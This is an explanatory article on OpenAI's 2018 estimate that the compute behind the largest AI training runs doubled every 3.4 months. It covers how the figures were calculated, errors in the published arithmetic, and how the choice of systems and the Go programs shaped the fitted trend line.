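# OpenAI's 2018 estimate that the largest AI training runs doubled every 3.4 months

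## What training compute is and what a doubling time says

*AI and compute* (2018) is a short analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of how much arithmetic goes into training the largest artificial intelligence systems. OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, published it on its website on 16 May 2018. Using data on fifteen systems, it estimates that the computation behind the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000 times. Growth has continued since, though more slowly. According to *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020.

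OpenAI originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and noted that doubling every 18 months, one version of Moore's law (the long-running trend in computer chips, explained below), would have produced only a 12-fold rise. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves this wording. OpenAI later changed the doubling time to 3.4 months and the comparison to a 7-fold rise under a two-year Moore's law. The change to 3.4 looks like a better rounding rather than a new estimate, since the original chart caption, which AI Impacts also preserves, gave the fitted line a doubling time of 3.43 months.

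The 300,000-fold rise runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet, a network with 60 million adjustable numbers that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics cards and won the 2012 ImageNet recognition contest by more than ten percentage points. Computer vision largely switched to neural networks as a result.

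AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, learned the board game Go by self-play, generating its own training data by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of training, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and that it was stronger still after 40 days.

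### The arithmetic of training

A neural network computes its output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, and training adjusts those numbers until the outputs are good enough. For each training example, such as a photograph with its correct label, the computer first does a forward pass, running the photograph through the network layer by layer to get an answer. It then does a backward pass, using the error in that answer to work out which way to change each parameter and by how much. It repeats this for every example in the data set, and usually goes through the whole set several times, each of which is called an epoch.

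The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass. For each layer the computer needs two sets of derivatives, one for the layer's parameters and one for its inputs, and each takes roughly as much work as running the layer forwards. One forward and one backward pass together therefore cost about three forward passes, which gives the formula in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide based largely on OpenAI's methods:

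training compute = operations per forward pass × 3 × number of examples × number of epochs

The factor of 3 is a rule of thumb, because the ratio of backward to forward work can range from 1:1 to 3:1, depending on the layer and on how many examples the computer processes between updates.

One example is the original Transformer, the 2017 translation network whose design most later language models share. Epoch AI counts about 310 million operations to run one token (a word or a piece of a word) forward through it. Training took 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens including repeats. Multiplying 310 million by 3 and by 7.5 billion gives about 7 × 10^18 operations. OpenAI's 2018 estimate for the same paper was 7.7 × 10^18. The two figures agree within about 10%, which is closer than this sort of estimate usually needs to be.

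### Units, and the difference between a speed and a total

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of hardware. People often confuse the two. This is a serious mistake because training compute is the total number of operations carried out to train one model, however long the run lasts.

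OpenAI reported its totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 86,400 seconds. That comes to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which OpenAI rounds to 10^20. Like a kilowatt-hour, the unit measures an amount by multiplying a rate by a time. The Transformer's 7 × 10^18 FLOP is about 0.08 petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI counted an addition and a multiplication as two operations, whereas some authors count the pair as one and so get half the total. It gave every operation the same weight regardless of numerical precision. It also ignored ensembles, in which a team trains several networks and averages their answers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a much larger database of AI models, follows the same rules on pairs and precision, so neither rule requires a conversion when comparing the two sources' figures.

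A thousand chips that each perform 10^12 operations per second complete one petaflop/s-day of training compute in a day. One such chip would need a thousand days to do the same amount. In practice both would take longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of theoretical peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, and Epoch AI puts the typical figure for large runs at 30 to 50%. Multiplying a chip's advertised speed by the length of the run would therefore overstate the total by a factor of two or three.

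The size of a data centre is also a poor measure of the compute used to train one model. An operator can split a data centre among many jobs, and in 2018 OpenAI believed that most neural-network compute went into running finished models for users rather than training. Teams could also usefully apply only a limited number of chips to one model at once. OpenAI chose compute per model because it thought this was most likely to track how powerful the best models were.

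### Why count compute at all

OpenAI named three things that drive progress in AI: better algorithms, data and compute. The first two are hard to measure, because algorithmic improvements have no agreed unit and data can be anything from labelled photographs to a game that supplies endless new positions. OpenAI called compute "unusually quantifiable". It has a unit, and readers can often work out the amount used from a published paper even when the researchers don't state it. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) studied compute for the same reason in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*.

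Compute is an input, and a better algorithm can get the same result from fewer operations, so 300,000 times the compute does not mean a system 300,000 times as good. OpenAI said that more compute led predictably to better performance in many areas, but that huge runs sometimes only exposed the weaknesses of the algorithms. It also said that important results still came from small runs, and gave the Transformer as one example.

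### From a ratio to a doubling time

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time, T, is how long it takes to multiply by two. Two measurements are enough to calculate it:

T = months between the measurements × ln 2 / ln(ratio of the later to the earlier)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula divides the elapsed time by the number of doublings. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18.2 doublings. AlexNet won its contest at the end of September 2012, and DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero about 61 months later, in mid-October 2017. So T = 61 × 0.693 / 12.61, or 3.35 months, which is very close to OpenAI's 3.4 months.

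The doubling time depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two compute estimates, so large errors in those estimates change it relatively little. If the AlexNet estimate were too low by a factor of three and the AlphaGo Zero estimate too high by the same factor, the true ratio would be about 33,000, one-ninth of the estimated ratio, but the doubling time would lengthen only to about 4.1 months. If both errors were reversed, it would shorten to about 2.9 months.

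To turn a doubling time in months into growth per year, the formula is:

yearly growth = 2^(12/T)

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5 times | 1.06 | about 205,000 times |
| 5.2 months | 5 times | 0.69 | about 3,000 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 0.30 | 32 times |
| 18 months | 1.6 times | 0.20 | 10 times |
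| 24 months | 1.4 times | 0.15 | 5.7 times |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 300,000 times is about five and a half of them. Anyone projecting the trend forward needs to be careful, because seemingly small differences in doubling time compound, as the last column shows. After five years, the growth from a doubling time of 3.4 months is almost 70 times the growth from one of 5.2 months. Even rounding matters. OpenAI also described its trend as roughly a factor of 10 each year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 3.6 months and gives 100,000 times over five years, half the figure for 3.4 months.

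### Moore's law as the yardstick

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* traces it to Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, who drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and projected a doubling every year until 1975. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, revised his projection to a doubling every two years. The 18-month figure in OpenAI's first wording comes from another Intel executive, David House, who was predicting chip performance rather than the number of transistors.

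The comparison with Moore's law gives a sense of scale, but Moore's law describes a single chip, while training compute also grows when a laboratory buys more chips, runs them for longer or keeps them busier. By OpenAI's figures, training compute rose 300,000-fold over a period in which Moore's law would have given a 7-fold rise, which leaves a factor of more than 40,000 to explain by other means. OpenAI gave some of the credit to chips designed for AI work, and most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

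### Fitting a line to many points

OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months comes from a log-linear fit, which uses every point on the chart, whereas the two-point formula uses only the first and last systems. The analyst plots the logarithm of each system's training compute against its date, so that exponential growth appears as a straight line. The fitted line is the one that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. If its slope is measured in orders of magnitude per year, the doubling time in months is T = 3.61 / slope, so a slope of 1.06 gives 3.4 months. An outlier, a point far from the rest, can pull the line towards itself, most strongly when it is at the beginning or end of the period.

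Real points scatter around the line, so a different set of systems would have produced a somewhat different slope. A confidence interval puts a range on that uncertainty. A 90% interval, for instance, comes from a method that would capture the true value about 90 times in 100 if repeated with fresh samples. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to 19 systems from 1952 to 2010, they got a doubling time of 21.3 months with an interval from 17.0 to 29.3, which is wide enough to include the two years of Moore's law. OpenAI gave its 3.4 months without a range. A range would have shown the uncertainty due to scatter, but it could not have corrected for a lopsided choice of systems or shown whether the line would continue beyond its last point.

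## May 2018: how OpenAI estimated the compute of fifteen systems

OpenAI charted fifteen systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to allow an estimate. Amodei and Hernandez worked out most of the compute totals from other people's research papers.

OpenAI estimated the training compute for most of the papers by counting the operations in the network. For what it called a significant minority, it calculated the total from the number of chips used and how long they ran. Where it could use both methods, it checked one against the other, and in most cases it also confirmed the result with the papers' authors. It aimed to be within a factor of two to three of the true figure.

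### Counting the operations

The counting formula is:

training compute = multiply-add pairs per forward pass × 2 × 3 × number of examples × number of epochs

The factor of 3 covers the forward and backward passes, and the factor of 2 converts each multiply-add pair into two operations. Epoch AI points out that chip makers usually count a pair as two operations when stating peak speed, even though the hardware executes it as one instruction. Without the factor of 2, the operation count would be half the chip-time estimate for the same run.

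ResNet, an image-recognition network from 2015, is an easy case because its paper gives the cost of a forward pass. OpenAI used 11.4 billion multiply-add pairs per image, 1.2 million images and 128 epochs:

11.4 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 128 ≈ 1.05 × 10^19 FLOP

That is 0.12 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI rounded during the calculation and published 0.117. For AlexNet, it used 0.75 billion pairs per image, the same 1.2 million images and 90 epochs, and published 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

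If a paper doesn't give the number of operations in a forward pass, software can often count them from the network's design, or a person can count them by hand. OpenAI showed the hand count for DQN, a DeepMind program from 2013 that learned to play Atari video games from screen images. DQN's first layer applies 16 filters at 20 × 20 positions on the image. Each filter covers 8 × 8 pixels in 3 channels, so the layer needs 20 × 20 × 16 × 8 × 8 × 3, or 1.23 million, multiply-add pairs. Two further layers need 0.66 million each, for a total of about 2.55 million. Training made 5 million updates of 32 examples each, which comes to about 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP, or 0.000027 petaflop/s-days.

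The DQN calculation covers only the updates to the network and leaves out the forward passes the program made to choose its moves. The omission is small for DQN, which reprocessed 32 stored examples at every update, but it could be very large for a program that examines many positions before each move, as the Go programs did.

### Working back from chips and days

The chip-time formula needs no knowledge of the network at all:

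training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × days × utilisation

AlexNet's two graphics cards were GTX 580s. OpenAI put the peak speed of one card at 0.00158 petaflop/s and took 5.5 days as the length of the run:

2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI's printed figure, again after rounding, was 0.0058, which is within 10% of its operation count.

The 0.33 is an assumed utilisation rate. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for graphics chips (GPUs) and 17% for ordinary processors (CPUs), based on its own experience, but used other figures when it knew more about a particular run. None of the published calculations uses the 17% figure. OpenAI said the chip-time method could easily be off by a factor of two, and occasionally by more.

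Five systems have both kinds of estimate, which allows a rough test of the assumed 33% utilisation. Dividing the operation count by the chips' theoretical maximum for the run gives the utilisation at which the two methods agree. This is 31% for AlexNet, 30% for the translation system Seq2Seq, 32% for the image network VGG, 23% for Neural Architecture Search and about 62% for the speech recogniser DeepSpeech2, for which OpenAI had assumed 50%. So 33% was a good guess for a typical run of the period, but it could be wrong by nearly a factor of two for any one system.

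### The fifteen systems

The table gives OpenAI's estimates in petaflop/s-days. Where a system has two estimates, the one from counting operations comes first. The years show when the work first became public.

| System | Year | Field | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | Image recognition | 0.0054; 0.0058 | Both |
| Dropout | 2012 | Image recognition | 0.0021 | Chip time |
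| Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets | 2013 | Image recognition | 0.0062 | Chip time |
| DQN | 2013 | Atari games | 0.000027 | Operation count |
| Seq2Seq | 2014 | Translation | 0.085; 0.093 | Both |
| VGG | 2014 | Image recognition | 0.098; 0.12 | Both |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | Image recognition | On chart only | No published arithmetic |
| DeepSpeech2 | 2015 | Speech recognition | 0.30; 0.25 | Both |
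| ResNet | 2015 | Image recognition | 0.117 | Operation count |
| Neural Machine Translation | 2016 | Translation | 79 | Chip time, adjusted |
| Xception | 2016 | Image recognition | 5.0 | Chip time |
| Neural Architecture Search | 2016 | Design of image networks | 22; 31 | Both |
| Dota 1v1 bot | 2017 | Video game | On chart only | No published arithmetic |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Go | On chart only | No published arithmetic |
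| AlphaZero | 2017 | Go, chess and shogi | On chart only | No published arithmetic |

Eight of the fifteen systems work with images, and the last three play games. DQN used far less compute than the rest, about a two-hundredth of what AlexNet had used a year earlier. The day after OpenAI published its estimate, Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018) included a comment by Quartz journalist Dave Gershgorn identifying DQN as an outlier. The slope of the fitted line depends partly on which systems are in the sample.

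OpenAI also listed six important results that had needed only modest compute, and left them out of the fit. Of these, the Transformer used the most, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. The 2014 translation paper *Learning to Align and Translate* used 0.018, over 600 times the figure for DQN, which makes DQN an odd choice for a chart of systems that "used a lot of compute for their time".

### The four systems without arithmetic

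AlphaGo Zero is the most important gap, because the 300,000-fold rise ends there. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives its training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. Dividing that by AlexNet's 0.0058 gives about 320,000, which fits OpenAI's "more than 300,000x". Carey thanks Hernandez for discussions, so the number may well have come from OpenAI. A forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), gives a similar figure of roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2,300 petaflop/s-days. This is a weak check on Carey's figure, because the post added newer systems to OpenAI's chart and probably took the AlphaGo Zero value from there.

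*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that, in the 2018 analysis, DeepMind's AlphaZero used 4.4 times fewer operations than its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. Combined with Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, this ratio implies about 420 petaflop/s-days for AlphaZero. Epoch AI's list of training runs by number of chips gives AlphaZero only 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1.3 petaflop/s-days.

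These two values differ by a factor of more than 300, which is far too much for utilisation to explain. The lower one may cover only the updates to the network and leave out the self-play games, in which the program runs its network on every position it considers. OpenAI's definition of training compute seems to include the games, since the program could not have learned without them, but readers can't tell exactly what was counted without the arithmetic.

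OpenAI built the Dota 1v1 bot, which played the video game Dota 2 against a single opponent, so it presumably had its own records of the training run. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), a month of self-play took the bot from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating top professionals. GoogLeNet, a Google image network from 2014, matters least of the four because it lies in the middle of the period and has several similar systems around it.

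### Problems in the published calculations

Most of OpenAI's printed arithmetic is correct apart from rounding, but the Seq2Seq calculation contains an error. OpenAI multiplied 652 million words by 0.38 billion multiply-add pairs, by 2, by 3 and by 7.5 epochs, and printed 7.3 × 10^18 FLOP. Those inputs give 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.13 petaflop/s-days instead of 0.085. Using five epochs instead of 7.5 would give roughly the printed figure, so one of the inputs may be wrong. The error doesn't affect the chip-time estimate of 0.093 petaflop/s-days, and it is well within OpenAI's stated margin.

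Hernandez and Brown later gave the *AI and compute* estimate for Seq2Seq as 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, about five times either printed value. The later figure probably includes all five networks that were averaged to get Seq2Seq's best translation results, since five times the chip-time estimate of 8.1 × 10^18 FLOP is 4.05 × 10^19. The 2018 analysis ignored such ensembles and so counted one network.

OpenAI counted more generously for Neural Architecture Search, a Google project that used one network to propose designs for others, then trained each design to see how well it worked. OpenAI included all 12,800 networks that the search trained, each for 50 epochs on 50,000 images, and arrived at 22 petaflop/s-days. Training only the winning design for the same 50 epochs would have taken less than 0.002 petaflop/s-days. Counting the whole search is defensible because the search was itself a learning process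 and was what the project set out to demonstrate. But it gives "a single model" a different meaning than it has for ResNet, whose estimate leaves out the other versions its designers tried. Epoch AI also counts the search, and its figure of 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 25 petaflop/s-days, falls between OpenAI's two estimates.

### The translation system and the factor of 32

The entry for Neural Machine Translation, the system that Google put into its translation service in 2016, contains the largest adjustment in the published arithmetic. The chip-time formula for the run in Google's paper is straightforward. It used 96 K80 graphics cards for 9 days, with a peak speed of 0.0085 petaflop/s per card:

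96 × 0.0085 × 9 × 0.33 ≈ 2.4 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI wanted the compute of the production model, the version that served Google's users, and the paper gave less detail about that. The production model had two to three orders of magnitude more data, but went through the data once instead of ten times. A hundred times the data at a tenth of the epochs means 10 times as many training examples processed, and a thousand times the data means 100 times as many. OpenAI took the geometric mean of those two, √(10 × 100), or about 32, which is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale:

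2.4 × 32 ≈ 77 petaflop/s-days

The printed figure is 79. With a factor of 10 it would have been 24, and with a factor of 100 about 240. The adjustment alone makes the figure uncertain by a factor of about three in each direction, which equals OpenAI's entire stated margin without counting any uncertainty about utilisation. The adjustment also assumes that the production model needed as much compute per example as the research model.

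The choice of model greatly affects where this point sits on the chart. The system was above everything before the Go programs at 79 petaflop/s-days, but would have been below Xception, a Google image network from about the same time, at 2.4. When Hernandez and Brown compared translation systems two years later, they used 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP for Google's system, a figure from the Transformer paper. That is 1.6 petaflop/s-days, about a fiftieth of the 2018 entry. The research model was the right one for their purpose because they were comparing scores on a standard translation test. OpenAI's larger number is reasonable for a chart of the biggest training runs, but it is much less certain than the other entries with published arithmetic.

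### What made the runs grow

OpenAI credited the growth partly to better chips, such as GPUs and TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), but mainly to researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

The published inputs support this. Neural Architecture Search used 800 chips where AlexNet had used 2. Each chip was 2.7 times as fast, and the run lasted 28 days instead of 5.5. Compute therefore rose about 5,500 times (400 × 2.7 × 5.1), with a factor of 400 from the number of chips and about 14 from the other two combined. Xception used 30 times as many chips as AlexNet, each 5.4 times as fast, and ran 5.5 times as long, for about 880 times the compute. Longer runs contributed about as much as faster chips for Xception and more for Neural Architecture Search, though OpenAI didn't list them as a separate cause.

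Hernandez and Brown split the trend into two components. One was Moore's law, and the other combined spending on chips with the ability to use them in parallel, because those two are hard to separate. They note that a researcher with a fixed amount of time is limited both by how many chips are available, which is mainly a question of money, and by how many can usefully work on one problem, which is a scientific question.

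Synced attributed the growth largely to hardware development, reversing the weight OpenAI gave to the two causes. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, called OpenAI's reading "totally backwards" in a comment to Synced. He argued that researchers use whatever machines they can get, and that the chart showed only that they could get more. This is a fair objection to treating the curve as a measure of how much compute progress required, but it doesn't affect the estimates themselves. It is also close to OpenAI's own point about willingness to pay.

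### Four periods of hardware

OpenAI divided the history into four periods according to how many chips a team could put to work.

Before 2012, researchers seldom used GPUs for machine learning, and any of the results on the chart would have been hard to achieve.

From 2012 to 2014, few teams had the software and equipment to train on many GPUs. Most results used one to eight GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1 to 2 trillion operations per second, and took a total of 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days of compute. AlexNet and Dropout fall in this range, and DQN is well below it.

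From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 5 to 10 trillion operations per second, for totals of 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. Larger runs had limited value because of the limits of data parallelism, in which each chip holds a copy of the network and processes its own share of the examples, and the chips combine their results into one update. Adding chips means either giving each one less work or putting more examples into every update, and beyond some point the extra examples improve the update very little.

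In 2016 and 2017 several techniques raised that limit, at least for some applications. Researchers learned to train with very large batches, which use many more examples per update. Architecture search could train thousands of candidate networks in parallel. In expert iteration, the approach behind AlphaGo Zero, a program searches ahead for better moves than its network would choose alone, then trains the network to imitate them. Many chips can play these practice games at the same time. TPUs and faster connections between chips also helped. OpenAI called AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero the most visible public examples of training at this scale, and thought companies might already be doing other such training for their products.

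These periods suggest that growth was less even than the straight line on the chart implies. Training runs grew when somebody removed a particular obstacle, and OpenAI's account gives no reason why obstacles should have been removed at regular intervals.

### The outlook in 2018

OpenAI saw several reasons why the trend could continue. Many start-ups were designing chips for AI, and some claimed their chips would deliver large gains in operations per watt within one or two years. Engineers might also get more operations for the same money by rearranging existing hardware. The new forms of parallel training could in principle be combined to multiply their effects, for instance if an architecture search trained each candidate on a very large number of chips.

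Companies could also spend more on training. OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and that a single run cost much less because the machines could be reused for other work. Companies already used most of their neural-network compute to run finished models, so they could switch some of those chips to training or afford many more. OpenAI's estimate of the purchase price may have been low. Carey quotes a report that the hardware used to train AlphaGo Zero had cost DeepMind as much as $35 million, though other projects shared it.

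However, OpenAI expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips, and physics to limit their efficiency. It said that "absolute limits remain far away" because the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. How far away depends on the growth rate. Spending that started at $5 million and rose tenfold each year would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years. Cheaper chips would delay this, but not by decades.

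OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, and said it could continue for "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough. It also said that past trends could not show how long this one would last or what would happen in the meantime. It advised starting to address safety and malicious uses of AI at once, because even a reasonable chance of rapid increases in capability justified acting early.

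### The corrections

Synced reported the original doubling time of 3.5 months on 17 May 2018, and Carey was still using it in July. In the revised summary, OpenAI attached a footnote labelled as a correction to the comparison with Moore's law, which suggests that it mainly meant to fix that comparison.

OpenAI made the contrast starker by changing Moore's law's doubling time from 18 months to two years, while the data on AI stayed the same. Growth of 12 times takes about 65 months at the 18-month rate, and growth of 7 times takes about 67 months at the two-year rate, so OpenAI had kept roughly the same period in both versions. Both figures are a little longer than the 61 months between AlexNet's contest win and the announcement of AlphaGo Zero. Over 61 months, Moore's law would have given growth of 10.5 times at the 18-month rate and 5.8 times at the two-year rate.

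The change from 3.5 to 3.4 months is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, but over five years it increases the projected growth by about 40%.

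## How the choice of systems and the Go programs shaped the line

OpenAI chose systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. This rule is reasonable for picking landmarks but loose for measuring a growth rate. It sets no cut-off for fame or compute, and apart from six results that OpenAI left out as too modest, OpenAI didn't say which systems it had considered. Another analyst could follow the same rule, choose different systems and get a different slope.

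### What a selection rule does to a slope

Choosing only systems that used a lot of compute doesn't in itself distort the growth rate. If an analyst always picked systems with ten times the average compute of their year, the whole line would move up on a log scale but keep the same slope. The slope changes only if the analyst is stricter in some years than in others. Accepting modest systems early on and only very large ones later makes the line too steep.

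It is hard to tell whether OpenAI chose systems that used a lot of compute for their time, because that depends on how fast compute was growing. OpenAI included DQN, the Atari program from December 2013, at 0.000027 petaflop/s-days. It left out the Transformer, from June 2017, at 0.089, which is 3,300 times as much. If compute doubled every 3.4 months, the standard for "a lot" rose about 5,000-fold in those 42 months, and the Transformer used less compute for its date than DQN. If compute doubled every five months, the standard rose only about 340-fold, and the Transformer used ten times as much for its date as DQN. OpenAI can't use the 3.4-month estimate to justify its choice of systems, because it calculated the estimate from those systems.

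The six results OpenAI listed but omitted were the Transformer, the translation paper *Learning to Align and Translate*, the Adam optimiser (a method for adjusting parameters), generative adversarial networks (pairs of networks that learn to produce images by competing), Word2Vec (which represents words as lists of numbers) and variational autoencoders (another way of generating data). For the last four, OpenAI gave only upper limits, from 0.006 petaflop/s-days for the adversarial networks down to 0.0000055 for the autoencoders. All but the Transformer date from 2013 and 2014. Omitting those five removed low points near the start of the chart, which if anything made the line flatter, while omitting the Transformer removed a low point near the end and made it steeper.

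The need for published detail could also affect the slope, since companies say less about commercial systems than academics say about their experiments. Sevilla and colleagues list this among the biases in their own, larger data set, along with a preference for papers in English and for models considered notable, which tend to be large and recent. They think the preference for notable models lengthens their doubling times, because the largest models grew more slowly than the rest in data running to 2022. In a sample that stops in 2017, including more large, recent models shortens the doubling time.

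### Changing the last system

Drawing a line from AlexNet to each of several later systems is the simplest way to see how much the trend depends on the choice of systems. These two-point lines differ from the regression that OpenAI published and exaggerate the importance of the last point, but they show which decisions matter.

Measurement error has little effect on the doubling time. If the AlphaGo Zero estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the outer edge of the margin OpenAI aimed for, the doubling time moves from 3.34 months to either 3.65 or 3.07, a change of about 9%. Changing the last system can shift it far more, as the table shows. The table uses OpenAI's chip-time estimate of 0.0058 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet, the 1,860 that Carey gives for AlphaGo Zero, and the roughly 420 implied for AlphaZero.

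| Last system | Months after AlexNet | Petaflop/s-days | Multiple of AlexNet | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 61 | 1,860 | 321,000 | 3.3 months |
| Neural Machine Translation | 48 | 79 | 13,600 | 3.5 months |
| AlphaZero | 62 | 420 | 72,000 | 3.8 months |
| Neural Architecture Search | 49 | 22 | 3,800 | 4.1 months |
| Xception | 48 | 5.0 | 860 | 4.9 months |
| Neural Machine Translation, without the data adjustment | 48 | 2.4 | 410 | 5.5 months |

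Xception, Neural Architecture Search and the translation system appeared within six weeks of each other in the autumn of 2016, yet they give doubling times from 3.5 to 4.9 months. The AlphaGo Zero estimate would have to be about 60 times too high for measurement error alone to explain the difference between doubling times of 3.3 and 4.9 months.

Apart from the Go programs, the translation system is the only one in the table that comes close to OpenAI's 3.4 months, and only because OpenAI multiplied its compute by √1000 to allow for the production model's extra data. Without that factor, the doubling time is 5.5 months. Getting 3.4 months without the Go programs therefore depends on a rough guess about how much data Google used.

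The first system is also open to question, because AlexNet wasn't the largest run of its day. Epoch AI lists DistBelief NNLM, a language model from January 2013, at 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, or 0.030 petaflop/s-days, about five times AlexNet. It also lists SB-LM, a language model from 2007, at 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly three times AlexNet. A line to AlphaGo Zero gives a doubling time of 3.6 months if it starts at DistBelief NNLM, instead of 3.3 months if it starts at AlexNet. Choosing famous systems favours a line that starts low and ends high, because AlexNet became famous for what it did with two graphics cards and AlphaGo Zero for what it did with a great deal of hardware.

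### Fitting the line again

The slope of a regression, which draws on every system, is

slope = Σ (t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

where t is each system's date in years, y is the logarithm (base 10) of its compute, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages. Each system's influence depends on t − t̄, so the Go programs, at the very end of the period, have about as much as a single point can have.

Thirteen of the fifteen systems have usable values. The exceptions are GoogLeNet and the Dota 1v1 bot. The fits below use each system's first public date and, where OpenAI printed two estimates, the one from counting operations.

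| Systems in the fit | Number | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All with usable values | 13 | 3.2 months |
| The same, plus the Transformer | 14 | 3.6 months |
| The same, plus all six omitted results | 19 | 3.2 months |
| Without DQN | 12 | 3.5 months |
| Without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | 11 | 3.6 months |
| Without DQN, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | 10 | 4.1 months |
| Those ten, with the translation system at 2.4 | 10 | 4.7 months |
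| Image systems only | 7 | 4.5 months |

The doubling time in the first row is close to OpenAI's 3.4 months, which suggests that the values and dates are about right. Scatter alone gives it a 90% interval of roughly 2.5 to 4.4 months, so most of the other rows are within the range expected from chance. A threefold error in the AlphaGo Zero estimate would change the result by less than 3%.

OpenAI's doubling time depends less on the choice of systems than the two-point exercise suggests. Removing both Go programs lengthens it only to 3.6 months, and adding the omitted results makes no difference unless the Transformer is the only one added. DQN affects the doubling time almost as much as the two Go programs together. It lies about 330 times below the line fitted to all thirteen systems, by far the largest gap, while AlphaGo Zero lies about ten times above it. Both make the line steeper because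 DQN's unusually low point falls in the first half of the period and AlphaGo Zero's unusually high point falls at the end. Removing DQN and both Go programs lengthens the doubling time to 4.1 months.

These differences still become large when the line is extended. Over five years, compute grows about 440,000-fold if it doubles every 3.2 months and about 25,000-fold if it doubles every 4.1 months. The fits also share most of their points, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A later regression by Sevilla and colleagues, on 31 models from the same period, is better evidence and gave 3.7 months.

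### Game systems at both ends of the chart

DQN and AlphaGo Zero, both game-playing programs, are the lowest and highest points on the chart. AlphaGo Zero used about 69 million times as much compute as DQN less than four years later, which is a doubling every 1.8 months. That rate doesn't show a trend, because DQN was a small experiment in learning simple video games, while AlphaGo Zero was a flagship project aimed at playing Go better than anyone ever had.

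A larger sample of game systems doesn't produce a clear trend either. Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate lines by field for 2009 to 2022. Training compute doubled every 6.0 months for 25 vision systems (95% interval 5.1 to 7.4) and every 4.8 months for 36 language systems (4.1 to 6.2). For 13 game systems, the central estimate was 4.5 months, but the interval ran from −4.1 to 35.5. A negative doubling time means compute was shrinking, so the interval includes both growth and decline.

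Sevilla and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: there are few game systems, different games may need such different amounts of compute that they are effectively separate fields, and researchers may not have pushed games forward as steadily as vision or language. They also note that the group mixes very large corporate projects with much more modest work. All of these problems apply to OpenAI's four game systems, three of which are the last three points on the chart. The early part of the line therefore mainly describes image recognition, and the final part describes games.

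### Why self-play takes so much compute

People had already labelled the photographs AlexNet learned from, so its total includes only the computation used to learn from those labels. A self-play program has to make its own examples, and making one takes far more computation than learning from it.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero chooses each move. The program follows one line of play until it reaches a position it hasn't yet examined, then runs its network on that position. The network returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win, and the program uses both to decide which line to explore next. After about 800 such steps, it makes a move and starts searching again for the other side.

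When the game ends, every position in it becomes a training example labeled with how often the search tried each move and who won. The program adjusts the network to predict both more accurately, then uses the improved network to play more games.

Creating one training example therefore takes about 800 forward passes through the network. A game of Go lasts around 200 moves, so one game needs some 160,000 forward passes. Learning from one example takes the equivalent of three, by the usual rule for a forward and a backward pass. If the program uses each position once on average, self-play takes about 270 times as much computation as the updates. AlphaZero accordingly used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs to play games and 64 second-generation ones to train the network.

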